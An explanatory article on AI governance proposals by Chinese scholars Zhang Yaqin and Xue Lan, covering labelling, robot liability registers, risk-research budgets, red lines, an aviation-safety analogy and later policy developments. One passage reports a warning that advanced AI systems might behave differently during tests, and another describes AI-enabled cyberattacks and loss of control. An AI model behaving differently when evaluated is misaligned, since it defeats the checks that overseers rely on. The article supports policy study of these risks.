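Xue's views matter partly because officials listen to him. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls him an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also directs a national expert committee on AI governance, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue*.

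### What did Zhang think could go wrong?

Zhang expected companies to apply large models widely over the next five years, and thought this would bring three kinds of risk. The China Development Research Foundation's summary of the panel gives them as follows:

- Models produce errors and false information.
- Models already "hallucinate", which means they make things up and present them as fact. These mistakes will do damage on a larger scale as AI moves into physical machines and living bodies.
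- People connect models to economic and financial systems, military systems and power grids.

A person can check a chatbot's answer before relying on it, but a robot may act on a mistake before anyone notices. Connecting models to important networks is also risky. If many banks use the same model, for example, they may all make the same mistake on the same day.

Zhang thought the risks were still manageable, according to Yicai Global's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*. He was more worried in another 2024 text, published by Tsinghua AIR, the institute he led, where he listed a risk to human survival and compared it to nuclear weapons and pandemics. In published accounts of the Beijing panel, Andrew Forrest, chairman of the mining company Fortescue, came closest to this concern. He warned that without regulation, a rapidly improving "super-intelligent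 species" would overtake humans, and he wanted people to be able to take over when AI went wrong.

### How would Zhang's proposals work?

Zhang wanted companies to label "digital humans" and other AI agents the way they label advertisements. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for someone, such as making bookings or writing and running code. He also wanted to link every robot to a person or company responsible for what it did.

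His third proposal was to regulate models according to their risk, which he described in two ways. In Beijing he talked about models used in different areas, such as the physical world and biology. In the Tsinghua AIR text, he said ordinary models needed little supervision, while the most advanced ones needed evaluation and limits on their use. Only the second approach would cover a very capable general-purpose model before anyone used it dangerously. Zhang's essay of 6 June 2024 combines the two.

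The last two proposals were to spend more on risk research and to set red lines. For the red lines, he pointed to the statement he had signed in Beijing two weeks before.

The link between robots and legal persons is the most original of the five. In an invented example of how it could work, a hospital in Beijing leases a robot from a company called Red Crane to deliver medicines. The robot, which runs on another company's model, brings a patient the wrong drug, and the patient is badly hurt.

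1. The patient's family finds the ID number on the robot.
2. The register shows that Red Crane is responsible for that number.
3. The family claims compensation from Red Crane, without first having to work out whose software failed.
4. If the robot's records show that the model was at fault, Red Crane tries to recover the money from the model's developer.

The register tells the family whom to sue. Courts would still need a law that says when Red Crane has to pay.

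The system fails if nobody registers the robot. Someone could download an open-source model, change it and install it in a second-hand machine with no ID. Zhang's Tsinghua AIR text partly addresses this by repeating the call he had signed in October 2023 for compulsory registration, including of open-source copies. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. But a government can't switch off copies it doesn't know about, or copies on computers in a country that refuses to help.

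Cross-border cases are difficult even when everyone registers. A software agent can work in China while running on a server elsewhere, and the company behind it may be a shell with an address in a third country. The family could identify that company and still never get any money from it.

Liability also does little to make a small company careful about very large harms. Suppose Red Crane has 2 million yuan, and its robots have a 1% chance of causing 100 million yuan of damage. The expected damage is 1 million yuan, but Red Crane can lose only the 2 million it has, so its own expected loss is 20,000 yuan. A safety measure that costs 100,000 yuan and removes the risk would be well worth it for society but not for Red Crane. Compulsory insurance could fix this for ordinary accidents, as it does for cars, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe that kills millions of people.

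### Is 10% for risk research less than a third?

According to Yicai Global, Zhang asked AI developers to spend 10% of their funds on studying risk. The official summary of the panel mentions increased investment but gives no figure. The IDAIS statements that Zhang had signed call for at least a third of research and development budgets.

AI Safety in China concluded that Zhang's figure was lower than the one he had signed. It probably is, but the two are percentages of different things. In his June essay, Zhang asked companies, national foundations and research institutes for more than 10% of what they invest in large models, while the figure he had signed was a third of research and development spending. If a company invests 10 billion yuan in large models, with 3 billion going to research and development and the rest to data centres to serve customers, 10% of the total and a third of the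 research budget are both 1 billion. If 9 billion goes to research and development, a third of that is 3 billion, three times as much as 10% of the total.

Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, also spoke at the Beijing forum and is easy to confuse with Zhang Yaqin. That month he called for at least 10 or 15% of AI research and development to go to safety. He said makers of nuclear power equipment devote 95% of their research and development to safety.

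Even 10% would be a big change. An estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety, according to the *Science* paper that Zhang Yaqin and Xue co-signed in May 2024, which Tsinghua University republished in full. Deciding what counts as safety work is harder. A company could reach 10% by relabelling the filters that stop its chatbot from insulting customers, without learning how to control a more capable system.

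### Why did Xue think AI was hard to govern?

Xue described five obstacles. One is that technology moves faster than law, because every law has to go through rounds of argument. Another is that companies don't know what worries regulators most, and regulators don't know what the technology might do. He said the two sides sometimes lack the same knowledge.

Another obstacle was that preventing AI misuse is more expensive than misusing AI. According to both the official summary and the fuller account by Geopolitechs (2024), Xue said that prevention costs far more than the harm AI might cause. He probably meant that an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to protect everything, since the literal claim would be a reason not to bother with prevention. The *Science* paper takes the opposite view, at least for extreme risks, arguing that being unprepared would cost far more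 than preparing too early.

The other obstacles Xue listed were international. Many organisations want a part in governing AI, and none is in charge of the others. Xue pointed out that China's government can regulate Chinese companies but not American ones, and that the UN may not be able to manage many companies. Rivalry between China and the United States makes these problems harder to solve.

He proposed five remedies: more safety research, especially with other countries; agile governance; self-regulation by companies; stronger global governance; and cooperation between China and the United States in place of the "small yard, high fence". That August, *Cutting-edge Trends in AI Development, Governance Challenges, and Response Strategies* (Xue and Wang, 2024) repeated the five obstacles and most of the remedies.

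Agile governance is the best developed of these. Xue explained it to Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026, in an exchange published in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). He said regulators should act quickly, accept that their rules will have gaps, and update them later. They should also stop playing cat and mouse with companies and avoid heavy punishments where a nudge may work, unless there is a clear danger to the public.

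This does make regulators faster. China's interim rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, while the European Parliament voted on the AI Act almost three years after it was proposed. But filling gaps in the rules later works only if the damage in the meantime is tolerable. Once a developer publishes a model that can help people make a biological weapon, nobody can take it back, so rules for that kind of model have to work before its release.

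### Can AI safety work like aviation safety?

In an interview with China Newsweek on 19 March, Xue suggested that each country could manage the everyday risks of AI itself. "Bottom lines" on safety would be global, like the rules for civil aviation, because all countries have an interest in not losing control of AI. He also wanted to ban military uses of AI and keep the technology away from extremist organisations.

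Aviation is an attractive model because it has worked so well. A person who took a flight every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident, according to 2022 industry figures cited in the MIT Jameel Clinic's *Stratospheric safety standards*. Aviation also shows that rivals can share safety rules. Governments agree minimum standards through a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization. Each country certifies its own aircraft, and others accept the certificates if they meet those standards. A country can refuse entry to airlines it considers unsafe, which resembles the loss of market access that the IDAIS scientists proposed for countries with weak AI rules.

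The *Science* paper borrows another practice from aviation, the "safety case". Before a company does something risky, it has to give regulators a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the danger is acceptably low. This would help with Xue's information problem, because the developer, who knows the system best, would have to make the argument. The paper also recommends giving outside auditors deep access to a model from the start of its development.

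There are some important differences, though:

- Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes. Investigators find the cause, and manufacturers fix it in every other plane. This doesn't work if the first big accident is one that humanity can't recover from.
- Engineers understand planes far better than large models, so AI safety depends more on tests. The *Science* paper warns that advanced systems might behave differently during a test, which is not a problem anyone has with wings.
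- A plane has to land somewhere, and officials can ground it. A model is a file that people can copy thousands of times in an afternoon.
- An airline gains little from flying unsafe planes, since passengers avoid it after a crash. A country might gain a great deal from building powerful AI first.
- The main aviation treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, covers only civil aircraft. It offers no precedent for the ban on military AI that Xue wanted.

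The analogy is therefore good support for common minimum standards that each country enforces at home. It's much weaker support for self-regulation, because aviation and nuclear companies regulate themselves under regulators who can shut them down. Xue nonetheless recommended in Beijing that AI companies learn from how those two industries regulate themselves.

### Which proposals have become law or practice?

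Labelling was already partly law in China when Zhang proposed it. Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, required labels on AI-generated content that might mislead the public. The much more detailed Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require providers to add both labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in the file's data. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels. A provider may leave off the visible label if a user asks, but must make the user responsible for labelling and keep records for at least six months. The rules work less well against people who intend to deceive, because someone making fake videos with a downloaded model can leave the labels out.

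China also has a registration system, but it covers models rather than individual robots and agents. Developers must file a model with the internet regulator and meet its standards before launching it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that these standards put political security first, so a model that meets them may not have been tested for the dangers in the red lines.

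Making agents traceable was still only a proposal in March 2026, when Xue returned to the China Development Forum. He said agents brought new dangers because they can complete complex tasks on their own. In the China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on AI Governance* (2026), he cites an evaluation of 3,984 "skills" (add-ons) for the agent tool OpenClaw, which found security issues in 36.8% of them. He wanted monitoring throughout an agent's work, clear rules on whether the user or the platform is responsible, and tiered regulation. Zhang had asked for similar measures two years earlier.

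EU law regulates AI by level of risk. The second version of China's government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework revised its classification of risks, according to Fudan University, but the framework is guidance rather than law. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that China's leading AI developers generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules, not as a research priority of its own. That makes it unlikely that many of them spend 10% on risk research.

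The red lines have fared worst, because AI has been moving towards some of them. Zhang, Stuart Russell and other scientists met in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 for the fifth IDAIS meeting. In their statement, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they wrote that some AI systems could already carry out cyberattacks that used to take specialists weeks. They expected people with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and thought some damage was now likely. IDAIS had wanted in 2024 to stop anyone from building such systems, and by 2026 the scientists were also trying to limit the damage.

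They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyberattack ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They wanted this in a legal compact because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. For open models, they suggested removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, but said this would only slow the spread and was not a lasting solution. The *Science* paper had proposed a similar trigger in 2024, with strict rules that apply automatically once AI reaches certain abilities. This is a good answer to Xue's problem of pace, since lawmakers can agree on the rules before the dangerous model exists, but it depends on tests that detect when a model has reached the threshold.

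Xue hoped for cooperation with the United States, but this has led to more meetings than agreements. In February 2025 he presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris. According to AI Safety in China, this network of Chinese institutions describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. On 30 April 2026 he told Sanders at the US Capitol that international efforts were "not enough and not very effective". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and geopolitics. He had also listed the last two in Beijing. He suggested that the two countries work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols.

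Emergency protocols are probably the easiest of these to agree on, because neither country has to slow down or let inspectors in, but they would also do the least to prevent an emergency. By the end of July 2026, the two governments were reportedly planning talks on AI safety for mid-September, their first since Donald Trump returned to office (Pekingnology, 2026). In an interview that month, Xue said the world had to avoid a stage where AI keeps improving itself without human engineers. Xi Jinping also called in 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" (MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026).
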